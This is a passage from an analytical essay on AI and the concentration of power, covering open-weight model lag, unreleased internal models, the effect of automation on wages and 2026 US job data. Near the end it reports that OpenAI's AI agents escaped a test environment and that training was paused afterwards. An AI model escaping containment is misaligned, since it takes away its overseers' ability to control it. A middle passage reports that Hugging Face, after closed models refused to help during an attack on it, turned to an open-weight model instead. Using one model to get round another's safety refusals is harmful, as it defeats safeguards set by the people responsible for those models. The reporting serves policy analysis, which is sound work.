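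The comparison with oil states is less convincing about where the income comes from. Oil states sell to foreigners, so their own citizens can be poor without hurting sales, whereas AI companies sell largely to businesses that need ordinary customers. Drago and Laine reply that states, companies and very rich people could trade mostly with one another, buying land, energy and machines for their own projects. That is possible, but such an economy would be very different from today's, and until it existed, the owners of AI would have a commercial reason to want other people to have money.

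### Whether today's owners would stay on top

Drago and Laine expect that people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces human labour will have a permanent advantage. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy at present, because exceptional people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. But a company could copy an AI that does research as many times as it could afford the chips. People with capital could then buy skilled work directly, and a talented newcomer with no money could not beat a rich incumbent. In the future they describe, people trace their position to something a relative did before AI replaced human labour, such as working at OpenAI.

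Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks owning today's capital will not keep anyone in power for long. He compares its owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats dominated politics and had most of the capital, and the new canals, railways and factories needed a great deal of investment, so they seemed best placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force at best, in many countries peacefully.

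Millidge gives several reasons. The new wealth came from kinds of capital that landowners did not understand. They could not protect themselves by investing in everything, because much of the growth went to new firms that paid for their own expansion out of profits. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge the farmer nearly all the surplus as rent. He had no such knowledge of factories, so industrialists kept more of what they made. Investors also have limited control over the companies they own, because the managers know far more about them.

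Even a small loss to newcomers builds up over time. Suppose the original owners' wealth grows by half each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, they are about 58 times richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100% to less than 6%. Millidge therefore thinks people could live better than ever while steadily losing power.

In his account, the newcomers are AI agents that earn and keep their own money. But if AI is obedient, its owners would collect its earnings, so the newcomers would have to be human, perhaps the founders of AI companies or managers who can give the systems orders. In that case, the history of the aristocracy suggests that one elite will replace another, as industrialists replaced landowners, and not that elites will lose power altogether.

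Newcomers can take power from the old owners only if they have something the owners cannot buy. The industrialists had rare skills. Millidge mentions that few people knew how to build up an industry while many landowners could lend them money or land, so the industrialists could demand good terms. If AI makes skill cheap, the advantage moves to whoever owns scarce inputs, such as chips and energy. Those owners would be like landlords before industrialisation, when land was scarce and tenants were plentiful. The aristocracy also lost political power partly because workers could strike and riot for the vote, and automation would remove that pressure.

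The analogy is probably a good guide to the next few years, while few people know how to build AI and founders can still overtake older fortunes. It looks like a poor guide to a later period, when AI systems also know how to build AI. Drago and Laine could then be right that the winners keep their positions, even if Millidge is right that most of today's rich will not be among them. A head of state might do better than any of them, because ownership has value only while a government enforces it.

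### How concentrated AI is in 2026

The history of metalworking shows why it matters how many people can obtain a technology. Drago and Laine report research by McInnes and colleagues on bronze, which made excellent weapons but was very scarce, so small groups of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron later allowed states to arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated. People who expect AI to keep power spread out are in effect predicting that it will be widely available, as iron was. They point to the number of competing developers, models that anyone can download, and existing law.

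Computing power looks more like bronze, because a few owners control most of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

But the companies that use the chips often don't own them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic using 15–20% between them. That share could grow quickly. If the two companies started at 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80%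 of it within five years, although the industry might then struggle to keep building fast enough.

Neither owning chips nor using them shows who has power over whom. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, one of its competitors. The deal makes Anthropic stronger, but xAI could withhold the computing power. A count of chips also leaves out governments, which can give orders to any company on their territory. It is a poor guide to who can build good models, too, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models with a small share of the world's chips.

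Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the strongest evidence that power will stay spread out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match closed models' scores. In early December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag seems longer in hacking, which matters more to someone planning a coup. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a British government institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

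These models are also good enough to be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the best of them can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They can also replace a closed model when it refuses to help. When Hugging Face was attacked in 2026, safety restrictions stopped the closed models it turned to from helping. The company defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the Japanese technology site @IT, in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

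The number of months by which open models lag behind doesn't show whether people can run the models they download. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which argues for open models. Even so, Mozilla says most people who have Kimi K3 cannot run it, because the recommended setup is 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on a widely used index. So a downloadable model can give power to a company or a small state without giving much to an individual. When anyone can rent the same model, the advantage goes to those who can afford to run the most copies.

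It is also hard to know how much a lead of a few months matters. In ordinary business, a developer four months behind is a serious competitor. But if AI systems speed up AI research enough, the same four months could bring more progress than the previous several years, and the developer in front would then have the kind of decisive lead Bostrom had in mind.

Open models also depend on companies and governments being willing to allow them. Meta, which used to publish its models, has moved to a closed one, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, has tightened its terms. @IT reports that in July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. It accused Chinese firms of illicit distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. If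 the accusation is true, open models stay close behind closed ones partly because their makers can train on the closed models' outputs, and open models would fall further behind if companies stopped releasing their best closed models.

Existing constitutions, competition law and independent courts spread power and constrain both developers and governments. But governments can also use law to decide who gets AI. In June 2026, investors and executives told Axios, in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that they wanted clear rules on access to the strongest models instead of ad hoc government decisions. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their judgments. If a ministry's AI systems obey only the minister, a court ruling against her will have no effect. The law would protect people better if designers built the systems to obey court orders, which fits the safeguards that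 Davidson and colleagues propose.

Every published estimate of the lag compares open models with closed models that the public can use, but companies also have unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model for coding, agent work and generating data. The company said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though a smaller step than some earlier ones, and that training models it did not intend to release was part of its normal research.

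By November the gap appeared larger. On the 24th, Axios published an account based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported that the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

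The account relies on anonymous sources and does not measure the gap in months or points, so nobody can simply add it to the lag of open models. It does show that the published figures understate the distance between the public and the leading companies, but not that anyone inside the companies is misusing the models. The people Axios spoke to were mainly worried that the models were unsafe, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

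A company that withholds a dangerous model to protect the public still gains the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. They propose giving independent parties access too. Some companies let METR review their internal models in early 2026, but nothing required them to.

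## The end of wage income as a second break

Machines can replace people at work without outthinking them if they do what employers pay for at a lower price. In *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) therefore argued that the world may face two singularities in the next few decades, and that the economic one will probably arrive "well before" the technological one. He thought automation had hardly begun to destroy jobs in 2015 but would do so over the following thirty years.

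### Chace's argument and Hanson's reply

In *The Economic Singularity*, Chace (2016) predicted that machines would do anything people do for money "cheaper, faster and better". Most workers in rich countries provide services, for which they need to recognise what they see, understand speech and use language. Machines were already better than people at recognising faces and were catching up at the rest.

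Economists usually answer that people will work alongside machines and contribute creativity and empathy. Chace replied that most jobs need little creativity, and that machines can fake empathy well enough for many purposes. Economists also expect new kinds of jobs to appear, as they have before, but Chace replied that 90% of Americans work in jobs that already existed in 1900.

That figure may count against Chace's argument. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and very little of it a century later. If nearly everyone now does a job that existed in 1900, the old occupations absorbed the people who would have farmed, and the economy did not need many new ones. His argument depends on machines entering most occupations at about the same time, so that no large occupation is left to absorb the workers they displace.

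Chace expected even Americans to accept a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, once most of them were unemployable. He worried more about a society where most people live on such payments while a small minority owns most of the wealth and does all the economic activity. That minority would be tempted to separate from everyone else, first economically and then by improving their own minds and bodies. He borrowed the historian Yuval Harari's names for the two classes, "the gods and the useless".

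Hanson reviewed Chace's book in 2016 and noted that people in each earlier automation boom had also cited its main kind of evidence, impressive demonstrations, as proof that this time was different. Chace's argument rested on three premises: machines can in principle do people's jobs, they are approaching human ability at handling images and language, and they are improving exponentially. Hanson objected that similar statements could have been true for centuries and might stay true for centuries more. Technology can improve exponentially while displacing jobs at a fairly constant rate.

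Hanson also offered to bet $5,000 against $100 that AI would not have full human-level common sense within a decade. That decade has passed, and although people could still argue about who would have won, offering odds of 50 to 1 now looks far too confident. He was also willing to bet against a profound effect on the job market, which looks like a much better bet in hindsight.

Chace also expected the economy to contract once most people had no money to spend. Hanson replied that markets depend on average demand rather than the typical person's, which fits Drago and Laine's point that companies and very rich people could trade mostly with one another. If so, the loss of wages need not cause a crash that would force anyone to act.

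### Why a falling share need not mean a falling wage

Chace's claim concerns whether people can live on their wages. Writers often support such claims with figures for labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers, but the share and the wage can move in opposite directions. A standard formula shows how. Output Y comes from machines K and labour L:

Y = (K<sup>r</sup> + L<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>

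The number r describes how easily machines can stand in for people. At r = 0.5 substitution is easy. At r = −1 it is hard, because machines are of little use without people to work with them. (Economists usually state this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is 2 in the easy case and 0.5 in the hard one.)

Suppose labour stays at 1 while the number of machines rises from 1 to 100, and competition among employers sets each worker's wage at what her work adds to output. Labour's share of output is then L<sup>r</sup> divided by (K<sup>r</sup> + L<sup>r</sup>), and the wage is that share multiplied by output. With easy substitution (r = 1/2) and 100 machines, K<sup>r</sup> is the square root of 100, or 10. Output is (10 + 1)<sup>2</sup> = 121, labour's share is 1/11, and the wage is 11.

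| Substitution | Machines | Output | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (r = 0.5) | 1 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Easy (r = 0.5) | 100 | 121 | 9% | 11 |
| Hard (r = −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hard (r = −1) | 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.98 |

When substitution is easy, labour's share of income falls sharply, but the wage rises more than fivefold because output grows far more. When substitution is hard, labour is scarce and receives nearly all income, while 100 machines together bring in less than one machine did before. The wage rises to about four times its old level, but output only doubles.

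Even at r = 1, where a machine and a worker are interchangeable, the wage stays at 1 while labour's share of income drops to about 1%. Adding machines therefore never lowers the wage in this formula, and anyone who expects wages to fall has to make a further assumption.

The formula also assumes that substitution is as easy with the hundredth machine as with the first, which may not hold in any real economy. Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, found that in a network of industries with easy substitution, a limited rise in productivity can push the labour needed towards zero. They trace this result to the unlimited substitution that such formulas allow.

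### What makes wages fall

One such assumption is that machines take over tasks only people could do before. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain computing threshold, which rises as technology improves. The tasks complement one another, so the economy needs some of each.

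Automation then pushes wages in two directions. Output grows because plentiful machines can do more of the work, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. But workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of what each adds. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later.

In one example, there are ten units of machines for each unit of labour. The wage rises until machines do about four-fifths of all tasks, when it reaches almost seven times what people would earn without any machines. Soon afterwards it drops by about 85%. By the time machines do ten-elevenths of the tasks, labour is no longer scarce, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of machinery earns. Building more machines delays this point, so the result depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

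Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios for automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output and wages both grow by roughly 2% a year, much as they have for a century. If machines can do everything within twenty years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before that point. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large part of all work but leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse here too, but around the ninth year there are enough machines to make people scarce again, and wages recover.

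In these simulations, with the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose, the wage collapses to almost two-thirds below where it began. In the twenty-year version, it then stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year.

The first simulation is close to Hanson's position, since its technology improves exponentially but displaces people at a steady rate. Hanson and Chace therefore differ on whether human work has a long tail of ever harder tasks or a hardest task that machines will eventually reach. Korinek and Suh point out that a human brain has finite computing power, which is a reason to expect a limit on how hard the tasks can get. They also doubt that people can escape automation by moving to new occupations, because a new job usually recombines old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what you want, typing, and reading and judging the result.

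Their model also supports Chace on timing, because none of the collapses requires a machine that exceeds human intelligence. In the fourth simulation, wages collapse even though machines never become able to do every task. But that collapse would probably fail the third test for a second singularity, because wages recover without anyone reversing the technology.

Wages can also fall if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If minerals earn 10% of all income in the earlier example of interchangeable machines and workers, output is (K + L)<sup>0.9</sup>. As machines rise from 1 to 100, output grows 34-fold, but the wage drops by about a third, from 0.84 to 0.57, because workers must share the same minerals with more machines. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource to their gentlest simulation, wages peaked after about ten years.

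### The price of a machine that can do the job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but equally pessimistic about labour's share. He assumes that with enough computing power, machines can do all economically valuable work, and that computing power keeps growing. An employer will then never pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. If replacing an accountant takes $20 of computing an hour, she can earn at most $20 an hour. Her wage stays above zero because her work frees computing power for other valuable uses.

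People who find this too pessimistic often cite the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which implies that people should keep the jobs at which machines are relatively worst, even if machines are better at everything. Restrepo answers that the supply of people is fixed while the supply of computing power grows. If only people did an essential job, such as producing energy, it would eventually hold back the whole economy, so machines would have to do it too. He expects people to keep only some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, and even there the cost of replacing them with machines limits their wages.

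He estimates that a brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10<sup>21</sup>, which might one day rise to 10<sup>54</sup>. A few billion brains would then contribute only a tiny part of the total, and almost all income would go to the owners of computing power.

Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages. A competitive economy arranges production as efficiently as possible, so workers who stay in the economy with AI must add at least that much to output, and employers must pay them at least that much.

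This result seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's because the two use different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, whose workers need nothing but their own skill. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation lowers the wage to exactly what people would earn if they did every task by hand. Their workers lose the gains that partial automation had brought them, and today's workers have many such gains. A group that set up a zone without AI today would need to take factories, farmland and power stations with it. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if the economy relies on other scarce resources, for which the zone would have to compete. He adds that total income from wages and those resources would still rise, but that helps only people who own some of the resources.

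If machines really can do everything, the pessimistic result therefore seems more relevant for most workers. Both models also describe competitive markets. If a few companies controlled the machines and there were few other employers, wages could be lower than either model predicts.

In Restrepo's model, how abruptly wages change depends on what is holding automation back. If AI can already do a job but chips are scarce, machines take over gradually and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful but developers are still working out how to automate the job, they may succeed suddenly, and the pay of everyone who does it drops at once. A profession could then lose its high wages faster than its members could retrain, even if workers as a whole were gaining.

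Korinek and Suh suggest that a society could choose to reserve jobs such as priest and judge for humans, and that wages would keep growing if there were enough of these "nostalgic" jobs. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if a machine did the work sufficiently better. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best available diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Most would not, though they might still want a nurse to sit with the child.

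### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" differently from Chace. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, published in a journal in 2021), he uses it to mean a point where improvements in computing make the whole economy grow by more than 20% a year. He argues that this can happen only if information can easily replace other things, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Otherwise, even enormous improvements in computing would eventually stop mattering for growth, because people would still need things like food that information can't replace.

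In Nordhaus's simulation with easy substitution, capital ends up with nearly all income, yet wages grow by 200% a year by the eightieth year. His singularity could therefore make workers rich, whereas Chace's would leave most of them unable to earn a living. A rising share for capital is consistent with both, so forecasters could use wage growth, but not capital's share, to tell which is coming.

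Nordhaus listed seven signs that should appear as his singularity approaches and looked for them in American data.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending moves towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It moved slightly away from them between 1929 and 2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and slowed slightly | Negative |
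| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
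| Wage growth speeds up | In private business it slowed from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% after 2000 | Negative |

The two positive signs were also far from the level needed for growth to take off. In Nordhaus's simulation, that happens once capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace since 2000, the United States would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, and the share of information capital would take more than a century to get there. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

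This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but the data end between 2012 and 2014, before modern AI had any real effect on the economy. His dates also come from extending straight lines, a method that would miss the sudden acceleration he was looking for. The tests are more valuable than the dates because anyone can repeat them as new figures appear. Capital's share and the make-up of the capital stock are particularly useful, since statisticians can calculate both without judging how much computers have improved from one year to the next.

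### American jobs in 2026

The clearest recent sign of trouble is in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

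About half of the 1.5 million are jobs that disappeared. The rest are jobs that would have been added had the old trend continued, so the total depends on that trend being the right comparison. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

The figures for entry-level jobs point more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. High interest rates alone would not obviously produce that difference, although some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic.

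Newsmax's *White-Collar Recession Warning* (2026) reports that American labour costs rose by 3.3% in the year to the end of 2025, the slowest pace since early 2021 and only slightly faster than prices. But according to Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026), the analytics firm Revelio Labs found that 40% of white-collar workers who changed jobs in late 2025 took a pay cut of more than 10%, the highest share in at least a decade. Korinek and Suh's model would predict roughly this for people who crowd into fewer tasks, but an ordinary shortage of vacancies would have the same effect.

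Company finance chiefs do not expect a collapse in employment soon. In a survey that Black Enterprise also describes, their answers implied that AI would eliminate about 502,000 American jobs in 2026. That is about nine times the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI the year before, but only 0.4% of all American jobs. In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million people may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

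The American figures show a gradual decline in office work, but no break in wage income and nothing close to Chace's event. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 200,000 a year since 2023, and at that rate they would take some 160 years to disappear. Average pay was still rising, and Winnerman, in *The May Jobs Report Is Two Reports*, gives an unemployment rate of 4.3% for May 2026, which is low by historical standards, although white-collar payrolls had shrunk for 31 months in a row by then.

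In Korinek and Suh's example, wages keep rising until machines have taken over about four-fifths of all tasks, so good wage figures would be normal shortly before a collapse and offer less reassurance than they seem to. A forecaster would learn more from how many tasks still need people, and how quickly that number is falling, than from the unemployment rate.

Governments could probably still reverse the drift. Irwin and Brown report a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, to spend some of the income from AI on jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers who can choose between employers can demand better pay and conditions. Cash would replace their income but not that bargaining power, which also gives them political influence. The plan would become harder to carry out the longer employers go without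 hiring beginners, because people who never get a first job do not gain the experience they need for the next one.

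## A social break that comes before the technology

If enough people believe that superhuman machines are coming, they may strike, vote, invest or arm themselves, and the resulting upheaval could come years before the machines, or instead of them. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, calls this a social singularity. It begins when people's responses become powerful enough to redirect how companies develop AI, how others use it or how governments control it, so protest or slow regulation alone is not enough.

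### How a belief becomes a cause

Jedlička starts from the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that if people define a situation as real, it becomes real in its consequences. The sociologist Robert Merton's best-known illustration is a run on a bank. Customers hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their savings. The bank has lent out most of the money, so it cannot pay them all, and it fails because they believed the rumour.

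People who expect a technological singularity to be a disaster may organise to stop it, and if they succeed, their prediction will look wrong. Their fear may instead speed up its arrival. The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb helped persuade the American government to build one, although Germany never came close.

Jedlička points out that the political effect of layoffs also depends on what the public thinks caused them, even when people blame AI for layoffs that resulted from a company's own bad decisions.

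Beliefs have little effect until people organise around them. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists. Movements adopted his prediction as a programme, and their opponents organised against it. Jedlička imagines a similar division over AI. People who work for AI companies or depend on them for business might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". People who have lost jobs or independence to AI might form an opposing bloc, and many of them would be skilled professionals who know how to organise.

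People's private experience of machines could draw them to either side. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such machines may want to defend them. But psychologists describe reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat, and a machine that watches and advises people all day could easily provoke it.

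A short upheaval can have permanent effects. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and the Union's victory in the Civil War did much to settle which one the country would use. A short crisis over AI could likewise set lasting rules. These rules would probably differ from place to place, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government has more control over companies and public debate. A country that stopped AI development might therefore only move it elsewhere.

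### Resistance as a brake

Jedlička developed the idea while criticising accounts of gradual disempowerment. He objects that the feedback loops in these accounts only reinforce people's loss of influence and leave out the opposition that growing harm can provoke, even though disruptive technologies have repeatedly met with such opposition.

The accounts are incomplete in this respect, though Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer. They assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. That is plausible late in the process, when strikes have lost their force. Opposition would be most effective early, when AI companies still depend on engineers, builders and power workers. This supports Jedlička's view that a social break could come before the technological one, but gives less support to his view that opposition makes gradual disempowerment unlikely, since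 people may not notice the harm until their opposition no longer matters.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made a shorter version of the argument in the 1998 debate that Hanson organised. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". The resistance he had in mind included equipment failures, power cuts and "outraged humanity". A small group that raced ahead of everyone else would still need physical supplies and have to protect them from people who envied it.

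A simple equation shows what a resistive term can do. Suppose that capability x grows at a rate equal to its own square:

dx/dt = x²

If capability x grows at a rate of x² and starts at 1, it becomes infinite at time 1. Subtracting a resistance of 0.5x, which grows in proportion to capability, only delays the singularity to about time 1.39. But with a resistance of 0.01x³, which is tiny at first and grows faster than x², capability levels off at 100. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that Benford's term is less simple than he suggested, because opposition that only keeps pace with AI may delay a runaway without preventing it.

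Max More, a philosopher who took part in the same debate, expected resistance even if nobody was outraged. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, because it would need money and people's cooperation and so would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Companies had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve.

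More's argument concerns what happens after a superintelligence exists, so it doesn't rule out an earlier social break. If institutions adopt powerful AI slowly, people have longer to see it coming and to organise, which may even make such a break more likely.

### De Garis's war

The most violent version comes from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He was already predicting in 1989, in an essay published as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), that ultra-intelligent machines would create the main issue in global politics. He made the full case in a 2005 book. In a later summary, *The Artilect War*, he expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions of people.

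An artilect, short for artificial intellect, is a machine trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. De Garis expects people to divide over whether to build one. Cosmists want to build artilects and see this almost as a religious duty. Terrans want to prevent it because artilects might exterminate humanity. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, which Terrans would find just as threatening.

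As household robots get smarter every year, the public becomes alarmed and political parties form around the question of whether to build artilects. Opponents assassinate company bosses and burn down robot factories. The war starts because Terrans realise that once artilects exist, humans will have no chance of defeating them, so they must attack while their enemies are still human. Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm themselves in advance.

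All of this could happen even if no artilect is ever built. The war requires only two groups who both believe that one is coming, which makes it the purest case of a social singularity. The argument for acting before a deadline is sound as far as it goes, and states have started wars because they expected a rival to become too strong later.

De Garis's evidence for the scale of the war is poor. He predicts billions of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). No war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far more destructive.

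He also reports that his audiences usually split between 60/40 and 40/60 when he asks whether humanity should build artilects. He thinks such an even split will make the conflict more bitter. But he also noticed that most people, himself included, felt strongly drawn both ways, and such people seem more likely to accept a compromise than to start a purge. A government with the power to stop the Cosmists could also ban their research without killing them, an option he hardly considers.

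### Telling it apart from ordinary politics

Societies often change a technology's path without going through a discontinuity themselves. Opposition to genetically modified crops, much of it over harms that people feared but had not suffered, has kept them out of most European fields for decades. Yet few people outside farming and biotechnology noticed any change in how they lived. A social singularity has to include a discontinuity in society as well as a change in the technology's path. A law that delayed new AI models by a year would not qualify, but a general strike over AI that brought down a government might.

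Expectation of the technology must also cause the break, and some of Jedlička's examples do not meet this condition. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s were fighting machines already in use. Their revolts show that technology can provoke resistance, but they are weak evidence that the prospect of a technology alone can do so. Jedlička concedes that the revolts' direct effect was often brief.

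As Jedlička presents it, the idea is also hard to refute. If opposition stops AI, that is a social singularity. If AI arrives anyway, people ignored the warnings. If the authorities crush an uprising, they may strengthen the existing order for decades. If nothing happens for years, unrest may still break out suddenly. He says his framework is not a complete predictive model and is meant to widen the range of futures that people consider. That is a reasonable aim, but the framework cannot be used to predict what will happen.

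A researcher could test the idea by choosing a quantity in advance, such as the size of the largest training runs or the time between generations of models. For the idea to hold, the expectation of superintelligence would have to move that quantity well off its earlier trend, and the change would have to last after the alarm faded. If superintelligence arrived without such a change, the technological break would have come first.

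Jedlička's criticism of gradual disempowerment is easier to test, because it implies that opposition will grow as people lose work and influence. If people lost much of both over ten years and strikes, protests and votes against AI did not increase, he would be wrong.

### Why the participants might be surprised

There might be little sign of a social singularity even if it were close. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, collected evidence that revolutions surprise the people with the most reason to foresee them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In early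 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion.

Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political view that differs from your private one. In his model, people weigh the rewards of siding with the larger camp, and the punishment they avoid by doing so, against the psychological discomfort of pretending to hold a view. People who dislike the government therefore keep quiet while the opposition looks small. The more they dislike the government, the smaller the opposition they need to see before they join.

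In a hypothetical group of ten people, everyone privately wants a change. Ana will protest alone. Ben and Carla will each join once two others have, Dev once three have, and so on up to the last person, who will join only after the other nine. Ana protests by herself and nobody follows. Then Ben has a bad week and decides one companion is enough. He joins Ana, then Carla joins, then Dev, and soon all ten are protesting. An observer who had asked everyone's opinion in public the day before would have counted one opponent out of ten. Afterward, everyone admits to having been unhappy for years, so the revolution looks inevitable.

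A quiet society is not necessarily close to upheaval. If the last nine people had needed slightly larger crowds, Ben's bad week would not have set off a cascade. Such cascades are possible but rare, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes simulations designed to test whether Kuran's model can explain both.

The model fits AI only partly. In a democracy, people can safely tell a pollster or a neighbour that they hate AI, so public opinion there should surprise observers less than it did in Iran. Preference falsification is more likely inside AI companies, where a person's salary, shares and reputation depend on the project. The people who described staff worries to Axios in November did so anonymously.

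Staff may also pretend to be more alarmed than they are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the results but worries that candidates will name a practice just to get the job, which would mislead rival companies about what recruits want. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company's staff are more or less alarmed than they appear.

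### The pauses and proposals of 2026

OpenAI twice paused training of its strongest models in 2026. In August it disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, models learn from scored attempts at tasks. The largest reinforcement learning run it had planned stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, and later said that this pause lasted until 1 October.

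Both pauses came after something had already gone wrong, much as an airline grounds its planes after a fault. The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking, and the September one came after agents escaped from a test environment.

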